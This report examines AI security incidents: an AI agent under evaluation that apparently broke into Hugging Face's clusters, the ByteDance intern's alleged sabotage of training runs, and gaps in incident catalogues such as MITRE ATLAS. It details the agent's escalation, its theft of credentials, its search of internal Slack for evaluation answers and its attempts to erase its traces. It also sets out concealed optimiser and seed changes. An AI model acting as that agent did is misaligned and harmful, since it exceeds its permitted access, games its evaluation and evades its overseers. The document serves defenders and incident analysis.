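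The difference matters to anyone who runs a similar service, because an engineer who read only the first notice might have banned datasets with scripts but kept opening HDF5 files that refer to other files. Before the longer account appeared, trackr.live pointed out that Hugging Face's public library had stopped supporting dataset scripts in July 2025, and warned that the company's servers might still have run them. The HDF5 explanation doesn't require the servers to have run scripts.

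The later account is probably more accurate, because Hugging Face had decoded most of the agent's programs by then. Heber, who directs the HDF Group, the organisation behind HDF5, confirms that the format allows such references and did not run the agent's code (Heber, 2026).

The loader's one relevant defence was a list of approved web addresses, according to Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring. The list blocked the agent's early attempts to make the worker contact the cloud's metadata service, which issues temporary credentials. But it did not cover files on the worker's disk, so the agent turned to those.

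### From one worker to several clusters

The agent read local files to obtain the worker's source code and environment variables, which included secrets and access tokens. The source code may have helped the agent find the template flaw, which it then used to run its own code with the worker's permissions.

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the Italian technology company noze's summary of the longer account, reports that the agent, now running its own code inside the worker's container, used the metadata service to collect credentials for the node, the machine underneath the container. By 19:53 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to the summary, the agent had started a container that gave it full control of a node, and it spread its programs across eleven nodes.

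At 22:43 it used a stolen credential for a shared internal service. Someone had mistakenly added that service's account to the cluster administrators group, so the credential gave access to several clusters. According to Willison, it went from running code in a single container to administering several clusters in under 13 hours.

The agent also found a key for signing identity tokens, which let it produce valid tokens instead of stealing them. It joined the company's private network, where it could reach 181 devices, and gained permission to change code in Hugging Face's source repositories. It opened a pull request there to test the build and release system.

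| Date (2026) | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Preparing machines and communication channels |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Gathering information |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over nodes and clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing continued access, cleaning up |

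### How Hugging Face noticed, and what it counted

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it credits this system with linking the alerts that revealed the intrusion. According to noze, however, the longer account concedes that several security tools issued alerts during the attack but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. Both can be true if the system linked the alerts late.

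Hugging Face said in its notice of Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. The agent may therefore have had administrator rights for more than 39 hours, most of them over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day. trackr.live took this as a hint that its weekend response had been weak, though Hugging Face did not say so.

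Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, puts the total at 17,613 actions over four and a half days. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian's post of extracts from the longer account, gives the time inside the company's own systems as about two and a half days. The total therefore includes preparation elsewhere and answers that the agent submitted to its evaluation. It may still be too low, because investigators recovered only some of the agent's logs, from an outside machine it had used as a base.

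Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because the material looked like an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own machines. The agent had split up and encrypted much of its traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding that traffic.

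### What the agent read

Hugging Face says the agent accessed customer content only in five datasets connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. The agent also read records of customers' searches on the dataset service. In the text skybrian posted, Hugging Face says the five datasets contained solutions to the tests, but in Schneier's copy it says only that their names and files "suggest a connection" to such solutions. The more cautious wording is probably later, since Forlini reports that Hugging Face edited its account on 29 July and Schneier quoted it in August.

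"Customer content" does not include the company's own information, such as the credentials the agent collected. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published by outside researchers in September, reports that the agents also searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their evaluation.

The Swarm traces researchers reassembled more than 80,000 programs and messages from pieces of code that the agents had left on a public link-shortening service. Some contained Hugging Face access keys. The links had been public for more than two months. Hugging Face had not known about this collection, but told the researchers that it already had the same material in its investigation and had revoked the keys in July. Hugging Face may therefore have identified nearly everything the agents took, but it had missed one of the places where anyone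 could still find the material.

### Checking that public files did not change

With this much access, an intruder might have altered models that other people download, or poisoned a hosted dataset to affect models trained on it. On 16 July Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. By 27 July it had stated that the intrusion affected no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages other than the five datasets. noze lists several checks that support parts of this finding.

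| Check | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare published containers and packages with their expected hashes | They matched | Malicious code added before anyone recorded the hash |
| Review changes to the company's own code | No unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes | A change made under a real employee's name |
| Examine the dataset service's internal database | The agent read it but did not write to it | Changes made in other systems |
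| Examine records of network traffic | No bulk copying | Small transfers, such as a list of passwords |

The hash comparison is the strongest of these checks, if the agent could not also change the expected hashes. The traffic records are weaker evidence because a stolen key is so small. *Swarm traces* reports that the agents sent some data out through DNS lookups, as the counterfeit PyTorch package had done in 2022. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that data may have left even if the logs show no bulk copying. He adds that an intruder can have permission to change packages without releasing an altered one.

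None of the four checks compares the millions of public models and datasets with earlier copies. Hugging Face could automate much of this comparison. For a large file, such as a set of weights, its Git repositories keep a hash, and the file is in separate storage. If an intruder had replaced the file in storage, its hash would no longer match the one in the repository.

This comparison would not catch an altered model uploaded in the normal way with a stolen token, because the repository would record the new file's hash as correct. To find such an upload, someone would have to review the versions added during the intrusion and ask their owners about any suspicious ones. The agent could sign valid tokens for at least some internal services, so a familiar name in a log would be weaker evidence than usual of who had acted. Model owners who kept copies from before 9 July can compare them with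 the current files without relying on Hugging Face's records.

The agent's behaviour also makes tampering less likely. It was looking for test answers and had nothing obvious to gain from changing other people's models. Adrien Carreira, one of the investigators, told Forlini that whenever the agent sent the cloud service a destructive command, it requested only a simulation. However, Swarm traces found that the agents had tried to delete traces of their work, so gaps in the logs don't rule out tampering.

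The finding is well supported for Hugging Face's own containers and packages, but for hosted models and datasets it relies more on the company's own statements. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, but after the July account, noze noted that no independent investigation had confirmed it.

### Repairs

Hugging Face closed both entry flaws, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. It also blocked containers from reaching the metadata service, according to noze. That block would have prevented an important step of the intrusion even if the dataset flaws had remained.

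The HDF5 flaw was fixed in Hugging Face's own dataset software, not in HDF5, so other services that open strangers' HDF5 files may have the same weakness. Heber advises them to give the reading program access to as few local files as possible and to reject references to outside files unless they need them. He also argues that HDF5 should have a mode for untrusted files that refuses such references by default. In his view, the fact that the feature worked as designed "does not resolve the issue". Anyscale took a different attitude towards Ray in 2023.

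### A new kind of attack or a poorly isolated worker

OpenAI called the intrusion "unprecedented", and Hugging Face's first notice said the company had never handled anything like it. trackr.live considers it an ordinary failure to isolate a machine that handles untrusted files, and cites two research demonstrations from 2024. In one, the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious model file to run code in Hugging Face's model conversion service and steal the service's token. The other was Wiz's container escape. In both cases, as in July 2026, an untrusted file ran code on a machine that had too much access.

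In its longer account, Hugging Face largely agrees about the flaws. It calls the individual weaknesses "familiar" and accepts that a capable human attacker could have exploited them. But it argues that the scale was new, because the agent tried thousands of routes, replaced the ones that failed and buried the successful one among the rest. Willison (2026) similarly describes a "classic attack pattern" carried out unusually fast.

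The agent averaged one recorded action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Ordinary scanning software can send requests much faster, but it usually runs a fixed set of tests. This agent changed its approach when the list of approved addresses blocked it. Elastic notes that it also repeated actions that had already succeeded, sent malformed commands and left encryption keys behind.

Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. The event was therefore less surprising, but still new as a documented intrusion.

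Poor isolation explains the extent of the damage better than the agent's speed does. If the worker had held no useful credentials and been unable to reach the metadata service, even a fast attacker might have gained little beyond one replaceable container. Speed matters more where a defence is incomplete, because an agent can try many ways around it in a night. Most of the priorities Hugging Face lists, including short-lived credentials and blocked metadata access, would be just as useful against a human intruder. The main exception is detection, which now has to connect related alerts within hours, including at weekends.

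## Interference with training jobs at ByteDance, 2024

On 19 October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously" interfering with a research team's model training. The intern, a graduate student named Tian Keyu, already had access to the training machines, unlike the agent that broke into Hugging Face through a dataset. Tian admits disrupting a colleague's training jobs but denies the more serious accusation, that for months he secretly altered code and files so that two projects would train badly.

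### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

Tian worked in ByteDance's commercialisation technology team, which develops its advertising technology. An internal notice of 5 November 2024 said that he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, and that in June and July he had written and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), quotes the notice. ByteDance also reported him to his university and to two industry anti-fraud alliances.

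Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the interference affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost over $10 million. ByteDance called the claims "seriously exaggerated" (as translated in Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project*) and said its commercial operations and large language models were unaffected (Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*). Two days later, the Fortune headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (2024) still presented the $10 million figure as fact. ByteDance later sued for about $1.1 million. A company has little reason to understate its losses in court, so the rumoured sum was probably far too high.

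A recording also circulated in which the intern supposedly admitted uploading "malicious code". According to *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars*, a GitHub page called the recording fake the same day. It is therefore poor evidence of how the interference worked.

### Three accounts of the interference

Tian gave his account on a podcast on 12 October 2026, soon after news that his new company had raised nearly $30 million. Former colleagues replied with a long statement, signed by five people, that included extracts from code and internal records. The technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) compares the accounts in *田柯宇“投毒”疑云*.

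| | ByteDance | Former colleagues | Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | June and July | March to the end of July | About ten days |
| Method | Wrote and altered code | Altered PyTorch and a model's weights, killed processes, left back doors | Stopped or froze jobs about five times |
| Target | A research project | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku | One intern's jobs |
| Motive | Unhappy with the allocation of resources | Short of processors for his own project | To stop that intern from taking other people's machines |

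Tian said that the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs and that complaints to the team's leader had changed nothing. He used GPT to write a program to stop or freeze the intern's jobs, and called this "simple justice". He accepts that this was wrong but rejects the word "poisoning".

There was a real dispute over machines, according to interviews with several of the researchers that the business publication LatePost conducted in October 2026 for *还原田柯宇事件* (2026), republished by the portal 网易 (NetEase). Tian was developing VAR, an image generator, while another intern, Shoufa Chen, was training Goku, a model meant to generate video from text. The two projects shared one pool of processors without clear quotas. By agreement, certain team members could stop jobs that blocked a large experiment if they gave notice first, and Chen had done so. LatePost lists Tian among the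 members allowed to stop jobs, but Tian says he had no administrator rights and could only enter Chen's programs.

Tian may be right about the cause of the quarrel and still understate what he did. ByteDance's notice contradicts him on both duration and method, and his former colleagues give much more technical detail. Neither source is neutral, since ByteDance was about to sue him and the colleagues had lost months of work. Phoenix (凤凰网) checked the backgrounds of some of the statement's signatories and took the result as partial support for its authenticity (*被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). The check helps establish who the signatories are, but not what the code did. All sides agree that Tian repeatedly disrupted training jobs. Only the former colleagues say that he began in March and that he also targeted LlamaGen, an image-generation project.

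### How altered code can spoil a run without stopping it

During training, a program measures the model's error, called the loss, and a component called the optimiser moves each weight by a small step in the direction that should reduce it. The former colleagues say that Tian altered the optimiser so that it moved the weights towards a larger error. They also say that he doubled the step size while the log still showed the normal value, according to *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

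A model with a single weight *w* shows the effect. Suppose its error is *w*², so the best value is zero, and training starts at *w* = 1. The slope of the error is 2*w*, and each step subtracts the step size times the slope. With a step size of 0.4, the error changes like this:

| Optimiser | Error at the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| Step secretly doubled | 1 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
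| Direction reversed | 1 | 3.24 | 10.5 |

The doubled step still reduces the error, but more slowly, so an engineer might blame poor data or a badly designed model. If the intended step size had been 0.6, doubling it would have made the error grow. The same hidden change can therefore slow one training run and make another fail, depending on settings that engineers routinely adjust.

Another alleged change affected the order of the training data. When several machines train one model, each shuffles the same list of examples in the same way and takes its own share. PyTorch makes the shuffles match by starting them all from the same number, called the seed. The former colleagues say they found a version that used the current time in nanoseconds as the seed, so that every machine shuffled differently.

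Suppose two machines share six examples, and the first takes the odd positions in the list and the second takes the even ones. If both have the order 4, 1, 6, 3, 2, 5, they cover all six examples between them. If the second machine has the order 2, 6, 1, 4, 5, 3 instead, the first trains on 4, 6 and 2 and the second on 6, 4 and 3. Examples 4 and 6 are then used twice, and 1 and 5 are not used at all. The program reports no error, and engineers can't replay the run to look for the cause because the order changes with each run.

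The statement says Tian added random noise to the weights of T5, a language model that the LlamaGen project used to interpret text. He then allegedly rescaled the weights to their original overall magnitude, so a simple check of their magnitude would not have caught the change. The trouble stopped after LlamaGen's author downloaded T5 again from Hugging Face, but the team did not discover the cause at the time.

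### Why the team looked for a bug

Goku's training began to fail in May 2024, about a month after the project started. At first it stopped two or three times a week, and the loss sometimes jumped for no clear reason. By June it stopped every two or three hours. Code that had worked one day gave different results the next, and small tests ran normally while large ones failed.

Large training runs often fail without anyone's interference, as parts of the Apertus run did. Even the difference between small and large tests suggested a hardware fault. If each machine has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given hour, a test on eight machines has a 0.8% chance of losing at least one, while a run on 500 machines has a 39% chance. Sabotage that made each machine malfunction at random would produce the same pattern. The former colleagues allege something close to this, saying that code very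 occasionally made one machine skip its synchronisation with the others, which froze the whole job.

The engineers also found real or plausible faults. One batch of images had the wrong captions, and some image files may have been damaged, so Chen and his colleague Chongjian Ge inspected training images by eye. The infrastructure team ran nearly ten stress tests, each lasting hours, and built a system to remove faulty machines automatically, which once removed every machine in the cluster. Some engineers suspected the strong solar storm of May 2024. Another expert thought the team might have found an unknown flaw in Nvidia's technology, which excited them for a while because it would have been worth publishing.

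Chen had trained video models at Meta and told LatePost that he had rarely seen such unexplained faults there. But those models were smaller, so ByteDance's larger scale was a reasonable explanation. More than a hundred people, including Tian, eventually joined the group chat about the failures. The former colleagues say that he also attended troubleshooting meetings and changed his code in response to what he heard. His presence in the chat let him follow the discussion, but it doesn't prove that he changed his code because of it.

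### How they found the altered code

On 30 July a team member noticed strange code in the PyTorch files that load training data on one machine. According to the statement, the login records listed only Tian and the machine's owner. Tian said he had just wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day. On 31 July another colleague found many files in Tian's personal folder that appeared designed to disrupt training. The team spent the day matching them with the failures of the previous months, and ByteDance's security staff then questioned him.

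The folder is stronger evidence than the login record, which shows that Tian had used the machine but not that he had changed anything on it. Matching files to old failures is less certain because the team had months of failures to choose from, and some of them probably had ordinary causes.

### The lawsuit

ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court, which accepted the case on 25 November 2024. The company sought 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode (2024) reported. Lawsuits between Chinese companies and their employees are common, but suing an intern for so much is unusual, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). People inside ByteDance told Phoenix that the company had first left the matter to Tian's university, and sued because he kept denying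 responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. Tian denies blaming anyone else. He says he went to the police, after checking with ByteDance, to find out who had written the posts about him.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the ruling, reported that he also had to forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, which suggests the sum includes the forfeited wages.

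Tian called the award fair, but ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in late October 2026. Tian told LatePost that he could not discuss many details because ByteDance had asked for a closed hearing. The award confirms that he broke his contract, but it does not settle the dispute over optimisers and shuffled data. The rejection of the larger claim also does not show that the interference did little damage.

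### Insider access, code review and run records

Code review would probably have missed most of the alleged changes. Reviewers see changes submitted to the project's shared code, but according to the statement, the altered files were in the copy of PyTorch installed on the machines. The script that installed the altered files also restored each file's date, owner and permissions, so a list of recently changed files would have looked normal.

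Comparing hashes would have worked better, because restoring a file's date does not restore its hash. If LlamaGen's author had compared the old T5 file with the fresh download, the team could have learned in March that the old file had changed. This would have ruled out many other explanations, though it would not have shown who was responsible or even whether the change was deliberate.

The installation script reportedly ran with administrator rights. People who train models seldom need to modify PyTorch on a shared machine, so a team can start each run from a read-only container image and require a second person to approve changes to that image. This would not have stopped Tian from freezing the other intern's job, as he admits doing, because he could already access that intern's programs. To address that, the cluster would have to prevent users from controlling each other's jobs and record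 who stopped each job.

Records of a training run help an investigation only if the person under suspicion cannot change them. A training log contains what the training program writes to it, so an altered program can double the step size and log the normal one. Engineers can check the step size independently by saving the weights before and after a step and measuring how much they changed. ByteDance's login records were useful because the training program did not write them.

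Phoenix concluded that research teams need access limits and audits as well as trust. But treating every failed run as possible sabotage would be a mistake, because most failures have innocent causes and the suspicion would harm the team. Automatic checks of installed files are a better first step because they also catch accidental damage and don't require anyone to accuse a colleague.

### Whether it affected a released model

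No released model is known to have been affected. ByteDance said the interference was limited to a research project, and the former colleagues describe failures they noticed during development. Goku's first video model missed its deadline at the end of May, and its later test videos were still distorted. On 6 June a competitor, Kuaishou, released its video generator, Kling. The main losses appear to have been time, computing power and the team's confidence in its work.

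Stopping a job, as Tian admits doing, makes the system unavailable to its user. The alleged changes to PyTorch and T5 would be integrity compromises, but they would make a model visibly worse, so a team would be unlikely to release it. An insider with the same access might instead try to plant hidden behaviour, which would require training to succeed and the model to pass its tests, with the unwanted behaviour appearing only in chosen circumstances. Neither ByteDance nor the former colleagues accused Tian of this.

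## What incident catalogues record and miss

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, does not include the interference with ByteDance's training jobs, which the company confirmed in October 2024. The catalogue's July 2026 release also has no entry for the compromises of Ultralytics, LiteLLM, PyTorch Lightning or Mistral's client. Only two of its 68 case studies describe attackers who got into part of a real training pipeline. Other catalogues cover some of the missing events but seldom establish whether the attack affected anyone's models or training data.

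### What the catalogues collect

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue covers break-ins at ordinary organisations, and its ATLAS catalogue uses the same format for attacks on AI. Both divide an event into techniques, which are standard names for attackers' actions, so that defenders can compare attacks. Four other catalogues collect related events: the AI Incident Database, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the OECD's incident monitor, and the list of malicious packages in OSV, Google's vulnerability database.

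| Catalogue | What an entry describes | Where its content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | An attack on an AI system, real or staged | MITRE and outside contributors |
| ATT&CK campaigns | A series of related intrusions | Published reports and outside contributors |
| AI Incident Database | A numbered event involving an AI system | Press reports and public submissions |
| AVID | A weakness or failure, sorted by type of risk and stage of development | Partly ATLAS |
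| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard involving AI | News articles, summarised by AI |
| OSV malicious packages | A package version and how to recognise it | Security teams, including Google's |

Incident numbers on the front page of the AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1697 by September 2026. In incident 1697, a police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman. The database also includes some security incidents, such as the theft of credentials for cloud-hosted language models, but its total does not show how many attacks on training pipelines have occurred.

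OSV has the narrowest purpose. Its record for the malicious Mistral client, *Malicious code in mistralai (PyPI)* (2026), gives the affected version, four internet domains to look for and a three-sentence description. An administrator can use it to find infected machines, but it does not show who installed the package or what they lost. OSV published the record at 05:49 UTC on 12 May, more than two hours after the malicious version was removed from PyPI. The record also attributes the attack to TeamPCP without qualification, whereas Mistral named only the worm.

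### Counting the ATLAS case studies

The July release numbers its case studies from AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067 and gives each one a "type". A reader can repeat the count in two steps:

1. Keep the entries whose type is "Incident". MITRE gives this label to 18 entries and labels the other 50 "Exercise".
2. Of those 18, keep the ones in which an attacker, not a researcher, got into training code, a dependency, a training cluster or stored training data.

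Two entries remain, the counterfeit torchtriton package and the first campaign against Ray clusters.

A looser rule would also count attacks that poisoned training data through a channel open to anyone, without a break-in, which would add two entries. In one, somebody submitted many variants of the same ransomware to VirusTotal, a site where security companies share malware samples. Several companies then began classifying the variants as that ransomware, although most of the variants would not run. In the other, Twitter users in 2016 sent abusive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours.

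Two more entries are borderline. The people who got into Clearview AI's code repository were researchers, and MITRE's entry on the malicious models found on Hugging Face doesn't identify anyone who loaded them. Between two and six of the 68 case studies describe a real event in a training pipeline, depending on what counts as one.

Some of the excluded incidents nearly qualify. In July 2025 an attacker used an overly permissive GitHub token to add destructive instructions to Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The method resembles the attacks on build and release systems, but the altered software used a finished model and did not train one. Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 accounts to send some 16 million queries to its finished Claude models and copy abilities from them, but the laboratories did not enter its training systems.

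The catalogue is growing quickly in other areas. MITRE added 35 of the 68 case studies between November 2025 and July 2026, and most of those concern chatbots and AI agents. Eight of them are incidents, none of which reached a training pipeline. MITRE has also added techniques for attacks on agents, such as searching an agent's configuration for credentials (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

### Incident or exercise

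MITRE labels 40 of the 57 case studies in the May 2026 release of ATLAS as exercises. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training company, calls the case studies in that release "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals". The guide opens with an attack on a Microsoft system that MITRE labels as an exercise. Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS* more accurately describes the catalogue as a mixture of observed attacks and realistic demonstrations.

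The labels in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue are not entirely consistent. ATLAS classes researchers' entry into Clearview's repository as an "Incident". In January 2026 another researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant, and read real users' credentials, but ATLAS classes this as an exercise. The same researcher later published a booby-trapped add-on for the assistant, which 16 people downloaded and ran within eight hours. ATLAS also classes that as an exercise, although the machines belonged to members of the public.

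A company that submits a case study may describe it in stronger terms than the catalogue does. Trend Micro announced that its study of exposed container registries was based on "a real-world data poisoning attack". The ATLAS entry has the type "Exercise" and describes registries that outsiders could have altered, but not any that outsiders did alter.

Research exercises are still useful for drawing up a threat model. In one, researchers found that an attacker could poison ten large datasets by buying enough of the expired or for-sale web domains behind them. In another, researchers re-registered a deleted Hugging Face username and published a malicious model under its old address. Their code then ran on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which still offered the model under that address. Both exercises show workable routes into a training pipeline or its products, but they do not show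 that an attacker has used them.

### The torchtriton package in ATLAS and AVID

ATLAS describes the torchtriton attack in two short paragraphs and lists the attacker as unknown. PromptRiskDB's *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain*, which copies the ATLAS entry, divides the attack into initial access, collection and exfiltration (sending the stolen data out). The entry has no step for running the malicious program and doesn't mention that it ran only when other code loaded the package. It also omits the number of downloads and the uploader's claim to have been doing research.

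The dates also need checking. ATLAS gives 30 December 2022 as the date PyTorch announced the incident. The maintainers learned of it that day, according to the statement quoted in The CyberWire's *PyTorch incident disclosed, assessed*, and the public advisory followed a day later. The ATLAS data file also gives the entry's creation date as 3 February 2022, almost 11 months before the attack. Using that field to measure how quickly MITRE records incidents would produce a negative delay for this one.

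AVID's *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain* (2023) repeats the ATLAS text, including the mistaken announcement date. It adds the category "Software Compromise" and links the event to five stages of development, from understanding the data to deploying the model. These are probably the stages in which people use PyTorch, since no account of the attack describes disruption to all five. AVID has not changed the entry since March 2023.

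These catalogues draw on one another, so an event that appears in two of them may rest on one account. The ATLAS entry on Tay, for example, cites both AVID and the AI Incident Database. A researcher has to trace each entry back to its original investigation before treating agreement between catalogues as confirmation.

### The Ray campaign in ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE describes the first attacks on Ray clusters in both ATT&CK and ATLAS. The ATT&CK entry, *ShadowRay* (2024), lists ten techniques and gives Oligo's report as its only source. The ATLAS entry lists seven techniques. The ATT&CK entry mostly describes what the attackers did, while the ATLAS entry mixes this with what they could have done.

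| Detail | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Mining cryptocurrency on victims' machines | Recorded | Recorded |
| Copying password hashes | Recorded | Absent |
| Gaining full control of a machine | Recorded | Absent |
| Taking cloud keys and access tokens | Only "sensitive data" | Recorded as possible |
| Replacing victims' models | Absent | Recorded as possible |
| The second campaign, disclosed in November 2025 | Absent | Absent |

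The possible replacement of models is the most misleading detail. ATLAS lists it under supply-chain compromise, among the techniques the case "employs", but the explanation is only that stolen tokens "could allow the adversary to replace the victim organization's models". Oligo never reported that this happened. A program that counted techniques in the ATLAS data without reading the explanations would count a model replacement that nobody had observed.

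ATT&CK also has errors. It lists altering the file that a command shell reads when it starts as one of the attackers' techniques, but the supporting text describes them only as running commands in a shell. ATT&CK dates the start of the campaign to September 2023 and ATLAS to 5 September, a date that Oligo had suggested only as a possibility.

Both entries were out of date. In February 2026 the ATT&CK entry still covered events only up to March 2024, although Lumelsky and Elbaz had already published an article that reported new attacks through the same flaw and linked to the entry. MITRE edited the ATLAS entry on 31 July 2026 but left in a statement that Ray offers no authentication, which Ray had added eight months earlier.

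### The OECD entry on Mistral

The OECD's monitor uses AI to write summaries and to explain why each event is included. The OECD labels these texts as AI-generated and asks readers not to present them as its official views. According to the summary in the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, TeamPCP "stole 450 repositories containing Mistral AI's proprietary source code and training data".

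The figure of 450 repositories came from the attackers, who were trying to sell what they said they had. Mistral's advisory did not mention the repositories and reported no impact on the company's infrastructure. In the OECD's summary, Mistral reports only a breach connected with its software packages and states that core systems and user data were unaffected.

The summary may also overstate what the attackers claimed to have stolen. Repositories of model training code don't necessarily include the training data, and datasets for large language models are usually far too big for a code repository. The summary's "training data" could be accurate, or the software may have mislabeled training code as training data. Stolen code reveals how a company trains its models, but a stolen dataset may also contain other people's private information.

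The mistake also affects the classification. The monitor separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it has not. According to the generated explanation, the Mistral case is an incident because the theft violated intellectual property rights. That reasoning holds only if the theft happened. The event might well qualify anyway, since the malicious client was built to steal credentials from anyone who used it on Linux, but the explanation does not rely on this.

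*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a catalogue of cyberattacks that used AI, handles such uncertainty better. It grades the evidence for each entry, and a case supported only by the attackers' claims gets the lowest grade, "suspected". The grades concern whether the attackers used AI, but applying the same rule to the Mistral theft would have kept the claim in the record without presenting it as fact.

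### Who reports, and which events go missing

Most catalogue entries begin with a published report, so they reflect who has a reason to publish. Security companies reported eight of the 18 incidents in ATLAS. Organisations whose own product or service the attackers had abused, such as PyTorch or Amazon, reported six others. Of the remaining four, Ukraine's government response team, Ant Group's security staff and Microsoft's incident investigators reported one each, and the Clearview entry names no reporter.

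Security companies can study a package on PyPI or scan the internet for open Ray dashboards, but they usually can't see inside a private training cluster unless its owner hires them. Cryptocurrency miners are also easier to find than an altered dataset, and the dataset's owner might never report the change. The catalogues therefore probably undercount tampering more than cryptocurrency mining.

Catalogue entries also often lack a second source. In the November 2026 edition of *AI Hacking Incidents*, 201 of 289 entries depended on a single independent publisher, and another 31 were known only through an incident database. According to a warning on the site, its totals "show what got noticed and written up", and this is equally true of ATLAS.

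Catalogues that define incidents by harm also miss security failures that caused no known damage. Stawinski and Khan gained control of PyTorch's build machines but did no damage, and nobody has shown that an attacker used Microsoft's storage link. Under the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards, such events would at most be hazards, so a count of incidents would omit them even if they nearly caused serious harm. ATLAS can include demonstrations, but its July release includes neither case.

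Some details are missing because companies haven't disclosed them, such as how many users the 2024 Spaces intrusion affected. But the Ultralytics and ByteDance incidents were widely reported and still have no ATLAS entry. Someone has to write each case study, and a security company gains more from submitting its own discovery than a rival's or a newspaper's. People who catalogue AI attacks may also see an attack on a package as ordinary software crime, while people who catalogue malicious packages have no reason to ask what the victims were training.

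Delay may also explain why the newest cases are missing. Oligo disclosed the Ray attacks in March 2024, but MITRE did not add them to ATT&CK until that December or to ATLAS until March 2025. MITRE has sometimes been faster, and recorded Anthropic's report about copied abilities in just over five weeks. It last edited the July release only two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, so the absence of that breach means little. Delay is a weaker explanation for Ultralytics, which had been missing for more than a year and a half.

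### Private sharing of incident reports

Companies may report more incidents if their reports are not made public. In September 2024, MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing, which it compared to an aviation industry scheme for pooling safety information (MITRE, 2024). Trusted contributors submit reports of real incidents through a website, and the other contributors receive the technical details in protected, anonymised form. MITRE said the scheme built on two years of sharing among the organisations that work on ATLAS.

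This arrangement can help a contributor recognise an attack that has hit someone else. It adds little to the public count, because outsiders cannot see how many reports the scheme holds or whether any concern a training run. Removing the victim's name also makes it harder to tell whether an anonymous report and a published case describe the same event.

Secure AI, the project behind the scheme, was still active in 2026. MITRE (2026) described faster reporting of new incidents, easier ways to submit case studies to ATLAS and tools for imitating known attacks, and said further work was planned. The public results are mainly ATLAS entries and these tools, not the contributors' reports. MITRE thanked 16 companies for contributing to the latest phase, most of them banks, security companies and technology suppliers. The list includes Microsoft but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Those four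 may share information in other ways, but the list suggests that the people improving the main public catalogue mostly use and defend AI systems and seldom train the largest ones.

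## Why no tampering with a frontier training run has been publicly documented

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented an outsider or employee deliberately altering a frontier training run, meaning the training of one of the most capable models of its time by a leading laboratory. This may never have happened, it may have happened without anyone noticing, or a laboratory may have noticed and not disclosed it. The lack of public cases does little to show which is true.

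### What would count as a case

A counterexample would have to meet four conditions:

1. The run was training a frontier model.
2. Someone without permission changed data, code, weights or scores that the run used.
3. Whoever did it meant to change the finished model or spoil its training.
4. The evidence goes beyond the attacker's own claim. A statement from the laboratory or a court finding would be enough.

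Neither the interference at ByteDance nor the alleged theft from Mistral qualifies as documented tampering with a frontier training run. ByteDance said the interference affected only a research project, and copying Mistral's code would not have changed any model.

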